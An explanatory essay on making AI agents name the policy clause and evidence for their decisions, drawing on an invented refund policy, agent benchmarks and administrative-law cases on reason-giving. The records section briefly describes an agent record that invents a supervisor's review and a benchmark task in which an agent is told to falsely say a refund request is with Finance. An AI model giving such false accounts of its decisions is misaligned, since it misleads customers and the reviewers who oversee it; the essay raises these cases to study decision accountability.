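# Requiring AI agents to name the policy clause and evidence behind a decision

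## What does it mean to bind a decision to a policy clause?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out by calling software tools, for example to look up an order, hide a post or send a payment. Organisations now let such agents apply written policies to individual cases, either deciding the case or recommending a decision to an employee. Some parts of a policy are mechanical, such as a deadline counted in days, while others allow discretion, meaning a choice between outcomes that the policy permits.

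Amazon's customer-service agents can verify an order, confirm that the wrong item arrived and issue the refund. They call in a person only when the amount exceeds a pre-approved limit or the case needs human judgment (Wheatley, *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, 2026). Meta said that AI already did half of its content review work (Hutchinson, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, 2026). Meta employees have since complained that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up, while the company says the systems' error rate is 13% lower than that of human reviewers (Harrison Dupré, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). *CXBench* (2026) covers six regulated fields, including government benefits. Its 120 simulated customer-service tasks test whether an agent followed the required procedure as well as whether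 it finished the job.

One proposed safeguard is to make the agent name the policy clause it applied and the evidence that triggered it, in a form that software or a reviewer can check. A policy clause is one numbered or otherwise identifiable rule in a stated version of the policy. The evidence is the recorded facts of the case that meet, or fail to meet, the clause's conditions. The clause, the evidence and the link between them make up the agent's stated justification. Ordinary refusals often leave out part of this. In a sample log in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a support agent tells a customer that order 44119 is outside the 14-day refund window and that current policy rules out a refund. The agent doesn't identify the clause or say whether the rule has exceptions.

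### A refund refused on day 41

Exceptions are where the trouble starts, as a small invented policy shows. An online shop has these four clauses among its refund rules:

- **4.2** A customer may have a refund within 30 days of delivery.
- **4.3** The 30-day limit does not apply if the customer reported a fault in time, meaning within those 30 days.
- **4.6** The shop gives no refunds on final-sale items.
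- **4.8** Staff may make a goodwill refund where refusal would be unreasonable.

A customer asks for a refund. The item arrived 41 days ago, she reported a fault on day 12, and the shop sold it as a final sale.

The first three clauses give her a right to a refund when (*t* ≤ 30 or *f*) and not *s*, where *t* is the number of days since delivery, *f* means "fault reported in time" and *s* means "final sale". Her request is late, but she reported the fault in time, so *f* is true and the lateness doesn't matter. She still has no right to a refund, because the item was a final sale, which makes *s* true. Clause 4.8 permits a goodwill refund but doesn't require one. A member of staff might well think it unreasonable to refuse someone who reported a faulty item so promptly, but the shop may still refuse.

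An agent that refuses under 4.2, because 41 is more than 30, therefore reaches a permitted outcome on the wrong ground, when the right ground is 4.6. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of decisions under written rules, gives a very similar pair of model answers. One rejects a claim over a missed deadline despite a valid waiver, and the other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage. On average, about 40% of the correct answers that the benchmark could evaluate rested on incomplete grounds.

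The difference matters to the customer when she appeals. If the shop writes that she was too late, she will rebut this with her fault report from day 12. A reviewer who looks only at the disputed ground will then reverse the refusal and pay out on an item that 4.6 excludes, while one who rereads the whole policy will refuse her again for a reason she has never had a chance to answer. If she does not know about 4.3, she may never appeal, and will wrongly believe that a request eleven days earlier would have succeeded.

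If the shop writes instead that the item was a final sale, she knows what to check. If her receipt shows that the shop applied the label by mistake, clause 4.6 no longer applies. Clause 4.3 has already lifted the time limit, so the shop owes her the refund. If the label was correct, she can still ask for a goodwill refund under clause 4.8 and point to the fault.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse. A person seeking recourse treats the decision as valid and looks for something they could change to get a different one. A person contesting a decision starts from the possibility that it is wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it, such as an incorrect fact about them or overruling evidence that the decision-maker neglected. A mistaken final-sale label would be an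 incorrect fact. The fault report defeats only the stated ground, 4.2, so although it looks like neglected overruling evidence, the refusal still stands under 4.6. A notice that cites 4.2 therefore leads the customer to pursue the fault report, which cannot win her the refund. The paper focuses on predictive models, such as those used in credit scoring, which have no clause to cite. A written policy should make the customer's task easier, provided the notice cites the right clause.

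### Citing a clause and being held to it

The proposal comes in a weak and a strong form. The weak form is a citation requirement: the agent must write down a clause and evidence, but the two need not match. The refusal under 4.2 would satisfy it. Some designs don't require even this much. *trajectory-judge* (2026) sets out an eight-step procedure in which a refund agent must read the policy and confirm eligibility before it moves any money, but no step requires the agent to name the clause it relied on.

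Under enforced binding, separate software rejects a decision if the recorded facts do not satisfy the clause it cites. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe such a system. A server compares the rule and evidence that an agent declares with its own records, blocks contradictions, and sends doubtful cases to review. The agent's free-form rationale cannot authorize anything. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), the agent receives authority to act only after its structured justification passes inspection, whereas an ordinary audit message records an action when it is too late to prevent it.

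Enforced binding depends on how well the software represents the policy. A checker that tested only clause 4.2 would find that 41 exceeds 30 and accept the wrong ground. It has to treat 4.3 as an exception to 4.2, and it needs access to the fault report. Clause 4.8 is harder to check because no field in an order database records what is "unreasonable". Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets companies use fixed rules for steps that must be exact, such as payments, and leave other steps to the agent. Companies can also cap the agent's discretion. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a support agent may offer a small goodwill credit on its own, but anything larger needs approval from the finance department. A cap limits the cost of a bad judgment, but it doesn't help the agent decide who deserves the credit.

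### Justification and explanation

A justification gives the reasons a decision is acceptable under the rules, while an explanation gives its causes. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, using a loan example. A scoring model starts an applicant at 0.4, adds 0.3 for two recent defaults and 0.2 for a low income, and subtracts 0.1 for a stable job. The total of 0.8 is above the lender's threshold, so the lender rejects the application. These numbers show how the model calculated the score, but not why two defaults should be enough to refuse someone a loan.

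Several writers on law and ethics think that people affected by a decision need its justification more than an account of how the algorithm reached it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats an explanation as a rough guide to how an algorithm reached a decision, which doesn't show why the decision should have been made. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why a decision is correct does more for fairness, trust and the ability to contest the decision than access to the algorithm's inner workings.

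In the refund case, the justification for refusing is clause 4.6 together with the final-sale label. The explanation could be entirely different. For example, the model may have refused because of the 41-day figure or a line in its instructions about keeping refunds down. Both accounts can be true of the same refusal. A stated reason is faithful if it helped cause the decision, and it is a post-hoc rationalization if the agent supplied it for a decision already reached on other grounds. The customer cannot tell from the notice's wording which kind of reason she received.

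### Four ways a record can fail

A reviewer works from the decision record, the stored account of one decision with its clause, policy version, evidence, decider, time and route of appeal. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) distinguishes four properties of these records that people easily confuse.

Conformance means that the record has the required form, with its fields present, filled in, and consistent with one another. Software can check this without human help, but the requirements may be minimal. Brandes stripped records in a format he had designed down to the minimum allowed by its schema (the file that defines which fields a valid record must have). The result was still valid, even though all 19 fields that should have answered a reader's questions were empty. Stricter checks caught the empty fields, but no general check can tell a specific answer from a stock phrase that would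 fit any case.

A record is adequate if it is specific enough for a reader to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Stock phrases are too general for this. Only a reader can judge whether a record is adequate.

Fidelity means that the record accurately describes how the decision was made. The cited rule was the one the agent applied, the listed evidence was what it considered, and the named decider made the decision. Checking this requires a source outside the record, such as a log that the decider does not control, because a false record can have exactly the same form as a true one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a log written only by the audited agent cannot establish that every action is in it.

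Merits concern the decision itself: whether the rule was appropriate, whether the agent applied it correctly, and whether the evidence was enough.

Three records of the refund refusal, all with every field filled in, show how the properties come apart.

| Record of the refusal | Conformance | Adequacy | Fidelity | Merits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites 4.6, with "item not eligible" as the evidence and "contact the responsible team" as the route of appeal | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
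| Cites 4.6 and the final-sale label, and adds that a supervisor considered a goodwill refund, which nobody did | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Cites 4.2 and the 41 days, and lists the fault report and 4.3, which the agent read but did not apply | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The last record fails on merits because the agent misapplied the rule, even though the shop was free to refuse. It is also the most useful of the three to a reviewer, who can apply 4.3 to the listed fault report and find the mistake. If the agent had left out the fault report, the record would also have failed on adequacy. An operator might even order a falsehood like the invented supervisor. In another task in the enterprise benchmark, the agent has a standing instruction never to tell customers that the company has denied a refund, and to say that the request is with Finance when nobody has sent it there.

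Brandes constructed a comparable pair of records. In one, he falsely recorded a split vote among a dataset item's labellers as unanimous. The other was truthful, but it showed a system flagging a change to a clinical trial under a rule for changes made after enrolment began, when the change came before the study started. Both records passed every automatic check. A careful reader could catch the second error from the record alone, but could catch the first only by comparing the record with the labelling platform's log. Because Brandes wrote the records himself, they show that such errors can pass the checks, but not how often they do.

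### Better decisions, and decisions open to challenge

Supporters of binding hope it will improve decisions, since an agent that has to find the clause and the facts may notice on the way that clause 4.3 applies. They also hope it will let people challenge the decisions they get. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) identifies similar purposes behind the practice of giving reasons in law, where reasons are supposed to improve the decision and secure due process, meaning fair treatment in reaching it. The paper argues that explanations of machine decisions are unlikely to serve either purpose. It says explaining an output to the user probably won't improve the decision, because a prediction-making machine has replaced the human who would have had to think up the reasons.

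That objection is a serious one against a citation requirement, because an agent can satisfy the requirement after it has settled on an answer. It is weaker against enforced binding, because a decision that fails the match does not take effect, however the model reached it.

Helping people challenge decisions requires less of the model, because a customer can use a cited clause to contest a refusal even if the clause played no part in causing it. Brandes says a challenge needs a target and a route. In the refund case, the targets are clause 4.6 and the final-sale label, and the route leads to whoever can correct the label or make a goodwill refund. How much a given notice helps is less clear. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that few advocates of contestability have specified what an explanation must do to make a decision contestable. It adds that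 when an employee has the final say, the person affected also needs to know how the employee used the machine's recommendation. A clause cited by the agent does not provide that information.

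## Which reasons count in administrative law?

Public officials sometimes make the same mistake as the shop did when it refused a refund under clause 4.2 instead of 4.6. They make a decision they were entitled to make, but give a reason that doesn't support it. Courts have had to decide whether an official may substitute a better reason later, and what follows when the stated reason was not the real one. Their answers are part of administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers.

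### Why public bodies owe reasons

One hope is that having to give reasons disciplines the person who decides. According to Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, people expect judges to think more deliberately and follow the law more closely because they must write out their reasons and be accountable for them. But Stiglitz notes in *Bureaucratic Reasoning* that legal "realists" have long doubted that public reasons have much effect, and that researchers have seldom tested the question. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer writes that many judicial opinions, perhaps most, supply legal support for a decision that the judge reached partly on other grounds, such as efficiency or pity.

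Reasons make review possible. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about ending welfare payments, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the decision must rest only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing. To show this, the official should state the reasons and indicate the evidence relied on, but need not write a full opinion. In *Reasoned Administration*, Mashaw (2007) explains that the purpose is to ensure the hearing is not a charade. The citation requirement for AI agents similarly pairs a rule with evidence.

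Mashaw thinks accountability is only part of why officials should give reasons. Courts in America and Europe treat reasons mainly as a tool for catching errors, so the right to them depends on some other right, such as a right to a hearing. He argues that people are owed reasons even without such a right, because an authority that coerces someone without giving reasons treats that person as an object rather than as someone who can reason. As evidence, he notes that EU law requires reasons even for general rules that not everyone affected can challenge in court. Staszewski, in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, similarly argues that officials in a democracy should give explanations that free and equal citizens with competing outlooks could accept. On either account, a customer whose item really was a final sale should be told so, even though knowing it won't get her a refund.

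Finally, a reason commits the person who gives it. Schauer observes that a reason is nearly always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A court is likewise expected to follow its stated reason in later cases unless it can point to a relevant difference. If the shop grants a goodwill refund because the customer reported the fault promptly, the next customer who does so can ask for the same treatment.

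This commitment can extend further than a court wants, which is why courts sometimes prefer narrow reasons or none. Schauer's example is *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce agreements that barred people from buying homes because of their race. Its stated reason was that private discrimination becomes the state's own act when a court enforces it. Applied consistently, that reason would have barred courts from enforcing any discriminatory will or contract, and the Court proved unwilling to go that far.

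### The grounds given at the time

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires American courts to set aside federal agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges are supposed to examine the agency's reasons, not ask whether they would have made the same choice, so it matters which reasons they may consider.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had proposed a series of plans to reorganise it, which needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). While the SEC was considering the plans, the managers bought 12,407 of the company's preferred shares on the open market for about $328,000. Under the last plan, those shares would have become stock in the new company with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC found no fraud or concealment,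 but it refused to let the managers profit and required them to surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest.

The SEC said that it was simply applying principles that courts had already laid down for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that courts had laid down no such rule, and that managers were generally free to trade in their company's shares. Before the Court, the SEC made a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and that its own long experience showed why they should not trade during one. The Court accepted that the SEC had the power to act on a judgment of that kind. But the SEC had not based its order on one, and a court must judge an order on the grounds that the agency relied on when it made it, so the order could not stand.

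This is stricter than the rule for courts. An appeal court normally upholds a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, since sending the case back would waste time. *Chenery* treats agencies differently because some of their decisions depend on a judgment that Congress has given to the agency alone. If the agency hasn't made that judgment, the court can't make it for the agency. The refund policy contains a similar judgment in clause 4.8, which leaves the choice to staff. An agent that stopped at the 41 days never made that choice. Clause 4.6 leaves little to decide once the final-sale label is established, so a reviewer could apply it as well as the shop could.

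After the managers won the first case, the SEC reconsidered, revised its rationale and reached the same result. The managers challenged the new order, but in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947) the Supreme Court upheld it as an allowable product of the agency's experience. Justice Black, dissenting in the first case, had complained that the Court was sending the matter back only so that the SEC could use more words. He had also warned that demands for detailed findings could bog agencies down in "a quagmire of minutiae". He was right that the managers would end up no better off, but they did get an order based on a judgment that the SEC had actually made, and they could attack that judgment directly.

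A reason given at the right time may still fail to support the decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required a rational connection between the facts an agency finds and the choice it makes. The federal road-safety agency had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It later concluded that automatic seatbelts, which most manufacturers planned to use, would not protect people effectively, and cancelled the whole requirement. That finding was a reason to stop accepting automatic seatbelts, but it cast no doubt on airbags. The Court held the cancellation arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

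The refusal under clause 4.2 has the same gap, because the 41-day finding is true but doesn't support the outcome. *State Farm* also suggests that a decider should consider the obvious alternatives within the existing policy, which for the shop would mean the goodwill refund.

### New reasons nine months later

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) shows how strictly courts can apply the timing rule. The case concerned DACA, a programme that let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children stay for renewable two-year periods, work legally and receive some federal benefits. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the department, ended the programme, saying it was unlawful. A trial court found her explanation too thin and gave the department a chance to provide a fuller one. In June 2018 Duke's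 successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memorandum that left the decision in place. She argued that DACA was unlawful, that its legality was doubtful enough to justify ending it even if it was lawful, and that there were policy reasons to end it, such as sending a message that the government would enforce immigration law.

Everyone agreed that the department had the power to end DACA, but they disputed which of these reasons the Court could consider. An agency whose explanation falls short can either explain its original reasons more fully, without adding new ones, or make a new decision with any reasons it chooses, as long as it follows the procedure for new decisions. Nielsen had chosen to explain the old decision, so the Court disregarded her second and third grounds. It treated even the doubt about legality as a new reason, because an agency may choose to keep a policy whose legality is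 uncertain, whereas a finding of illegality presumably requires it to act.

Justice Kavanaugh thought that the bar on late reasons applied to lawyers defending an agency in court, not to the head of the agency. He argued that making Nielsen issue a new decision with the same content would be a useless formality. The majority replied that the problem was when the reasons were given, not who gave them. Reasons given at the time let the public respond promptly and make people more confident that the agency did not invent them for the lawsuit. Late reasons force everyone to respond to a justification that keeps changing. Kavanaugh's objection has some force where the outcome is certain to be the same, but in this case it was not. Duke's original reason, like the one in *State Farm*, covered only part of what she had done. The legal objection was to the work permits and benefits, yet she had also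 ended the protection from deportation without considering whether to keep it. She had also ignored how much people had come to rely on the programme. A department that considered these points might have ended DACA more slowly, or only in part.

### Looking behind the stated reason

In all these cases, the courts judged the agency's stated reason. They did not ask whether it was the reason that moved the official, and American courts generally do not. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), firms operating in a livestock market challenged rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed. The trial court allowed them to question him under oath about how he had reached his conclusions, including how thoroughly he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his subordinates. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the questioning was improper.

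The protection gives officials a strong incentive to write down their reasons when they make a decision. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway route without stating why, and he later submitted sworn statements explaining his decision. The Court dismissed them as after-the-fact rationalisations and sent the case back for an inquiry in which he might have to testify. Mashaw remarks that officials who don't want to spend time in court explaining past decisions would do well to give reasons when making them.

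The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) tests the limits of that protection. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. His only stated reason was that the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But internal documents showed that Ross had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director, who did not know why Ross wanted the question, saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get a request from two offices that had no role in enforcing the Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General, and its letter requesting the data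 drew heavily on material from Ross's staff. The department then declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

A majority held that the decision was reasonable on the evidence and reasonably explained, but a different majority sent it back because the stated reason seemed "contrived". Chief Justice Roberts, who was in both majorities, wrote that agencies must explain their decisions so that courts and the public can examine genuine justifications, and that accepting an invented one would defeat that purpose. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He warned that opponents of any policy could allege hidden motives and draw courts into endless searches for them.

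The decision is hard to reconcile with *Morgan*, because a court that declines to examine how an official reached a conclusion usually cannot tell whether the official's stated reason is false. Roberts relied on an exception for cases with a strong showing of bad faith, and he kept it narrow. An official can still have unstated reasons alongside the stated one, including political ones, and can take office already wanting a particular result. Ross's decision failed because the only reason he gave seemed to have played no real part in it. In the terms used for AI agents, the Court required a faithful reason, but only in the weak sense that the stated reason must have contributed to the decision, even if it was not the main cause.

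Under Roberts's opinion, challengers still need strong evidence of bad faith before they may question officials, yet questioning officials is one of the main ways to find that evidence. In the census case, the government itself gave the challengers grounds to look further when Ross filed a supplementary memorandum disclosing that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would make the request. The parties then agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record. An official whose files revealed less might well have avoided this scrutiny. The courts' usual restraint also rests partly on respect for another branch of government, a reason that does not apply to examining an AI agent's logs, though writers disagree about how much the true cause of a machine's decision matters when its written reason is sound.

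### A separate defect in EU law

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the duty to give reasons part of a right to good administration, along with the rights to be heard and to see one's own file. The European Ombudsman's code of good administrative behaviour adds that decisions affecting a person should contain individual reasoning and should not rest on brief or vague grounds.

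Authorities must give reasons partly so that people can decide whether to sue. In *Heylens* (1987), the French authorities had refused to recognise a Belgian football trainer's diploma without saying why. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that someone in his position must be able to judge, knowing the relevant facts, whether there is any point in going to court. The authority could give its reasons in the decision itself or in a later communication at his request. Sending the reasons later is consistent with the American rule on timing, provided they are the original grounds for the decision and not new ones.

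As Brandes explains, EU courts treat a missing or inadequate statement of reasons as a procedural fault, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. Two refund notices show the difference. The first cites clause 4.6 but gives only "item not eligible" as its evidence. The result is correct, but the notice would probably fail the duty to give reasons because the customer can't tell what to check. The second states that the customer applied on day 41 and that the limit in clause 4.2 is 30 days. This is clear enough to meet the duty, but the decision fails in substance because the reasoning is wrong. American courts tend to treat both faults as arbitrariness. In *State Farm*, the agency's failure to discuss an airbags-only rule was enough to make its decision arbitrary.

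Mashaw found that American and EU courts both want reasons that show how the main issues of fact and law were resolved, but don't require them to cover every detail of the proceeding. EU courts also read a statement of reasons in light of its context and the governing rules. A short statement may therefore be enough for a reader who already knows the background, but an ordinary customer is unlikely to know it.

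In *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, Fink and Finck (2022) examined how the duty to give reasons applies when EU bodies use AI systems to inform their decisions. They concluded that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several matters unclear, and that neither data protection law nor the draft AI Act filled the gaps. The final Act added a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) are more optimistic and argue that automated systems can be made to satisfy principles of good administration.

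In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude propose that US courts look harder at an agency's use of AI when the law leaves the agency a wide choice between competing values, when the AI does substantive work such as drafting a rule, and when rights or safety are at stake. Courts would be less suspicious of AI used to summarise documents. The proposal is about making regulations, but the point about choice also applies to individual cases, such as a goodwill refund under clause 4.8.

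### England, Canada and Australia

English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, but many statutes do, and courts add one where fairness requires it. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that prisoners serving mandatory life sentences were entitled to know why the Home Secretary had set their minimum terms. Where a duty exists, the reasons must be intelligible and deal with the substantial points at issue, but they need not set out every step of the reasoning. In *Ermakov* (1995), the Court of Appeal took a position close to the American one on later evidence, holding that an authority may clarify its reasons in court but may not fundamentally alter them. The legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, whose work Brandes summarises, warns that English public bodies may offer retrospective justifications for automated decisions. She suggests that the official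 named as the decision-maker may need a way to show that they did not simply adopt the system's output.

Canada doesn't require reasons for every administrative decision either, but where reasons are required, its courts examine them closely. *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada's leading decision on this, concerned a man born in Toronto whose parents were undercover Russian agents. An official cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. The Court found the decision unreasonable because the official's reasons did not address strong arguments that the exception covered only people with diplomatic privileges. The Court said that a decision-maker must justify the outcome through the reasons given, not just reach an outcome that could be justified, and that a court may not repair a flawed decision by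 supplying its own reasons.

Australia's High Court refused to recognise a general common-law duty to give reasons in *Osmond* (1986), a case brought by a public servant who had been passed over for promotion. Statutes again require reasons in many cases, and one is unusually precise about what those reasons must contain. Brandes reports that under the Acts Interpretation Act 1901, anyone required by statute to give written reasons must state their findings on the important factual questions and refer to the material behind those findings. This is very close to a legal requirement to record the evidence that triggered a decision.

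### What a decision record would need

Nobody designed these rules for AI agents, but they give a fairly definite idea of what a decision record should look like. It should exist by the time the decision takes effect. Brandes notes that a record written later may be accurate, but readers can't tell it from a rationalisation. His format therefore stores both the time of the decision and the time the record was made, and one of his automatic checks looks at the gap between them. The timestamp prevents the decider from replacing the reason unnoticed after someone complains. It does not make the reason true, since the census memorandum was on time and still failed.

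The record should also be specific enough for a reader to see how the facts led to the outcome. In the refund case, it should identify clause 4.6 and the source of the final-sale label. It should also include the reason the fault report doesn't change the result, because the customer is likely to raise it. Following *State Farm*, it should show whether anyone considered a goodwill refund. It doesn't need to cover every other clause of the policy. Justice Black's warning applies with some force to language models, which can easily produce pages of findings and leave the reader to look for the one that mattered.

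When an agency adds to its reasons after a decision, additions that explain the original ground must be distinguished from those that replace it. Suppose a federal agency ran the shop and its notice cited clause 4.6 and the final-sale label. Three months later, while the customer is challenging the decision, the agency wants to add to those reasons.

| The later addition | How the rule in *Regents* would treat it |
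|---|---|
| The agent took the label from the order page, which it had open at the time | The agency may add this, because it explains the original ground |
| The request was also too late under 4.2 | The reviewer should disregard this, because it is a new ground |
| A supervisor has now considered a goodwill refund under 4.8 and refused it | The agency may rely on this only by issuing a new decision, with its own date and reasons |

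Software can enforce much of this by locking the original record and storing each addition as a separate, dated entry. A person will sometimes have to decide whether an addition explains a ground or replaces it, as the justices in *Regents* had to decide whether "unlawful" and "possibly unlawful" were the same reason.

None of these duties automatically applies to a private refund desk. The Administrative Procedure Act covers federal agencies, Article 41 of the Charter covers EU institutions and bodies, and the English, Canadian and Australian rules discussed here cover public decision-makers. If an ordinary shop refuses a refund, the customer cannot rely on *Chenery* to hold it to the reason it first gave. A shop may promise reasons in its terms and conditions, and legislatures have required some private firms to give them, including lenders that refuse credit.

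## Where must a notice already name the specific rule or ground?

A few laws already require something close to the proposed safeguard. The strictest covers American health benefits and requires a notice to give the specific reasons for a decision and the specific regulations that support it. Laws on credit and on automated decisions in the EU require the main factors but not a rule. State agencies have worked under the benefits rule for decades, often using software to fill in the notices. The resulting court cases show that a notice can cite the law correctly without helping the recipient understand what happened.

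### Welfare and Medicaid

In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 welfare case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that recipients must get a notice before the hearing detailing why the agency proposed to stop their payments. After the hearing, officials had to state their reasons and evidence. Some recipients disputed the facts, and others disputed how officials had applied a rule.

Two of the plaintiffs illustrate the difference. New York stopped Juan DeJesus's payments because he had refused treatment for drug addiction. He said he didn't use drugs, so he needed to know what the city believed about him. Altagracia Guzman said she was in danger of losing her payments for not helping the city sue her estranged husband. She argued that the policy didn't apply to her circumstances, so she needed to know which policy the city was relying on.

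The Court found no fault with the content of New York's notices. The city used a letter and a meeting with a caseworker, which together evidently gave people the legal and factual grounds for the decision. An automated letter comes without a caseworker who can explain what it leaves out.

Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes that the federal government runs with the states, has had a written rule on notices since 1979. *Content of notice* (1979), in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires a notice to contain "a clear statement of the specific reasons" for the action and to identify the specific regulations that support the action, or the change in law that requires it. The notice must also include the effective date, the right to a hearing, and the circumstances in which coverage continues if the person asks for a hearing.

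This is almost a citation requirement. If it applied to the shop, the refund notice would have to name clause 4.6 and state that the item was a final sale. The rule doesn't mention evidence, but in *Barnes v. Healy* (1992), a federal appeals court held that a notice needs at least a brief statement of the facts behind the decision, and that a general explanation is not enough.

### Idaho's budget notices

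In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged cuts to the Medicaid budgets that paid for their care outside institutions. Every year, an assessor visited each person and filled in an inventory of needs about six pages long, recording, for example, whether the person needed supervision, assistance or total support to use the toilet. Software turned each answer into a dollar amount, added it to or subtracted it from a starting figure, and put the total in a notice.

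The notice had no space for the reason a budget had changed, although it cited a federal and a state regulation, described the calculation in general terms, and came with copies of the inventory and the budget spreadsheet. One plaintiff, K.S., had lost $8,668.41, about a fifth of her previous budget. The state said people could work out the reason by comparing the new documents with the previous year's. Judge Lynn Winmill tried this with K.S.'s spreadsheets and could not find the reason, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2012). Her condition had not obviously changed, but the form had, and the state might also have changed what it paid for some needs.

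The cited regulations did not help because they concerned budget-setting in general and would have been just as correct in a notice that raised K.S.'s budget. The attachments did not help either, since she had to find the few entries that mattered herself. Winmill refused to approve the notice and required a brief summary of any changes in the person's circumstances and in the Medicaid system that had affected the budget.

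Idaho objected to the cost, estimating that it would need two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and that upgrading the database to retrieve past records could cost millions. A former assessor replied that listing the changed answers, with a short reason for each, would take 30 minutes or less. Her example of a reason was that a guardian had reported that the person could now do laundry with supervision. Winmill accepted that explanations would cost something but thought the state had overstated how much. The federal appeals court upheld his ruling in 2015. According to Courthouse News, it held that a notice must be detailed enough for the recipient to "prepare a responsive defense".

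By 2016 Idaho had reached its third draft of the notice, which failed because an assessor could tick a box to show that she had "observed or verified" a change and write nothing more. If she relied on a relative's report that a man's speech and dressing had improved, he would not know why she thought so. The Idaho court suggested in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) separating "observed" from "verified" and requiring an explanation for the second. An agent's decision record could use the same distinction, because the meaning of "fault reported" depends on whether it comes from the customer's message or a technician's inspection. Both sides in Idaho agreed that the notice did not have to attach the supporting evidence.

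The 2016 decision also dealt with errors in the budgets themselves, which a clear notice could have explained but not corrected. Idaho started with records for 3,512 participants when it built the budget software, but could use only 733 of them, largely because the others contained errors or lacked data. State employees estimated that the software gave up to 10% or 15% of participants too little. When the state still let people ask for a human reconsideration, 62% of budgets went up afterwards.

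Appealing was difficult too. A manager could raise a budget only if the person needed more for "health and safety", but neither the legislature nor the department had defined the phrase, so managers used their own judgment. They told unsuccessful applicants that they had lost but not why. People also couldn't use the assessment booklet behind their scores as evidence at a hearing, because its publisher wanted to protect its copyright. Winmill gave the state 90 days to submit four plans:

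- to define "health and safety" and the documents a person must supply to meet that standard
- to let people see the relevant parts of the booklet and use them in an appeal
- to make sure that everyone had a suitable representative before an appeal began
- to improve the software and test it regularly.

The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that brought the case, says the state at first refused to disclose the budget formula, calling it a trade secret. The group also describes a later ruling in which a judge rejected a similar attempt to withhold the manual for another assessment tool.

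### Florida's termination letters

Idaho sent people too much data without giving a reason, while Florida's letters had the opposite fault. According to the State of Florida's *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026), the state has used one mainframe system for 35 years to decide who qualifies for Medicaid and to produce the letters that end coverage. After the pandemic, the state removed hundreds of thousands of people from the programme, many because it calculated that they earned too much.

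In January 2026 Judge Marcia Morales Howard ruled that the letters violated due process. She called them misleading and "often so vague and general as to provide no reason at all", as quoted in the Tampa Bay Times' *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid* (2026). The National Health Law Program, which represented the plaintiffs, reproduces a passage of her ruling in its *Chianne D Case Explainer* (2026). In it, she wrote that the letters did not make clear that coverage was ending, why, or which family member was losing it. The state argued that people could fill the gaps from other sources, but Howard found that no other written notice gave the reasons in enough detail for people to check the decision and decide whether to appeal.

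Her order required the state to give the household size and income it had used. With those two figures and the income limit, a family can check the decision. If the letter lists three people but four live in the home, the family knows what to appeal. In proposed findings filed after the trial, the National Health Law Program (2024) had argued that the system already stored case-specific information of this kind and that the state already printed it in other notices. If so, the notices omitted evidence that the system already had. The program also argued that the state could edit the standard reasons and legal citations that the system inserted.

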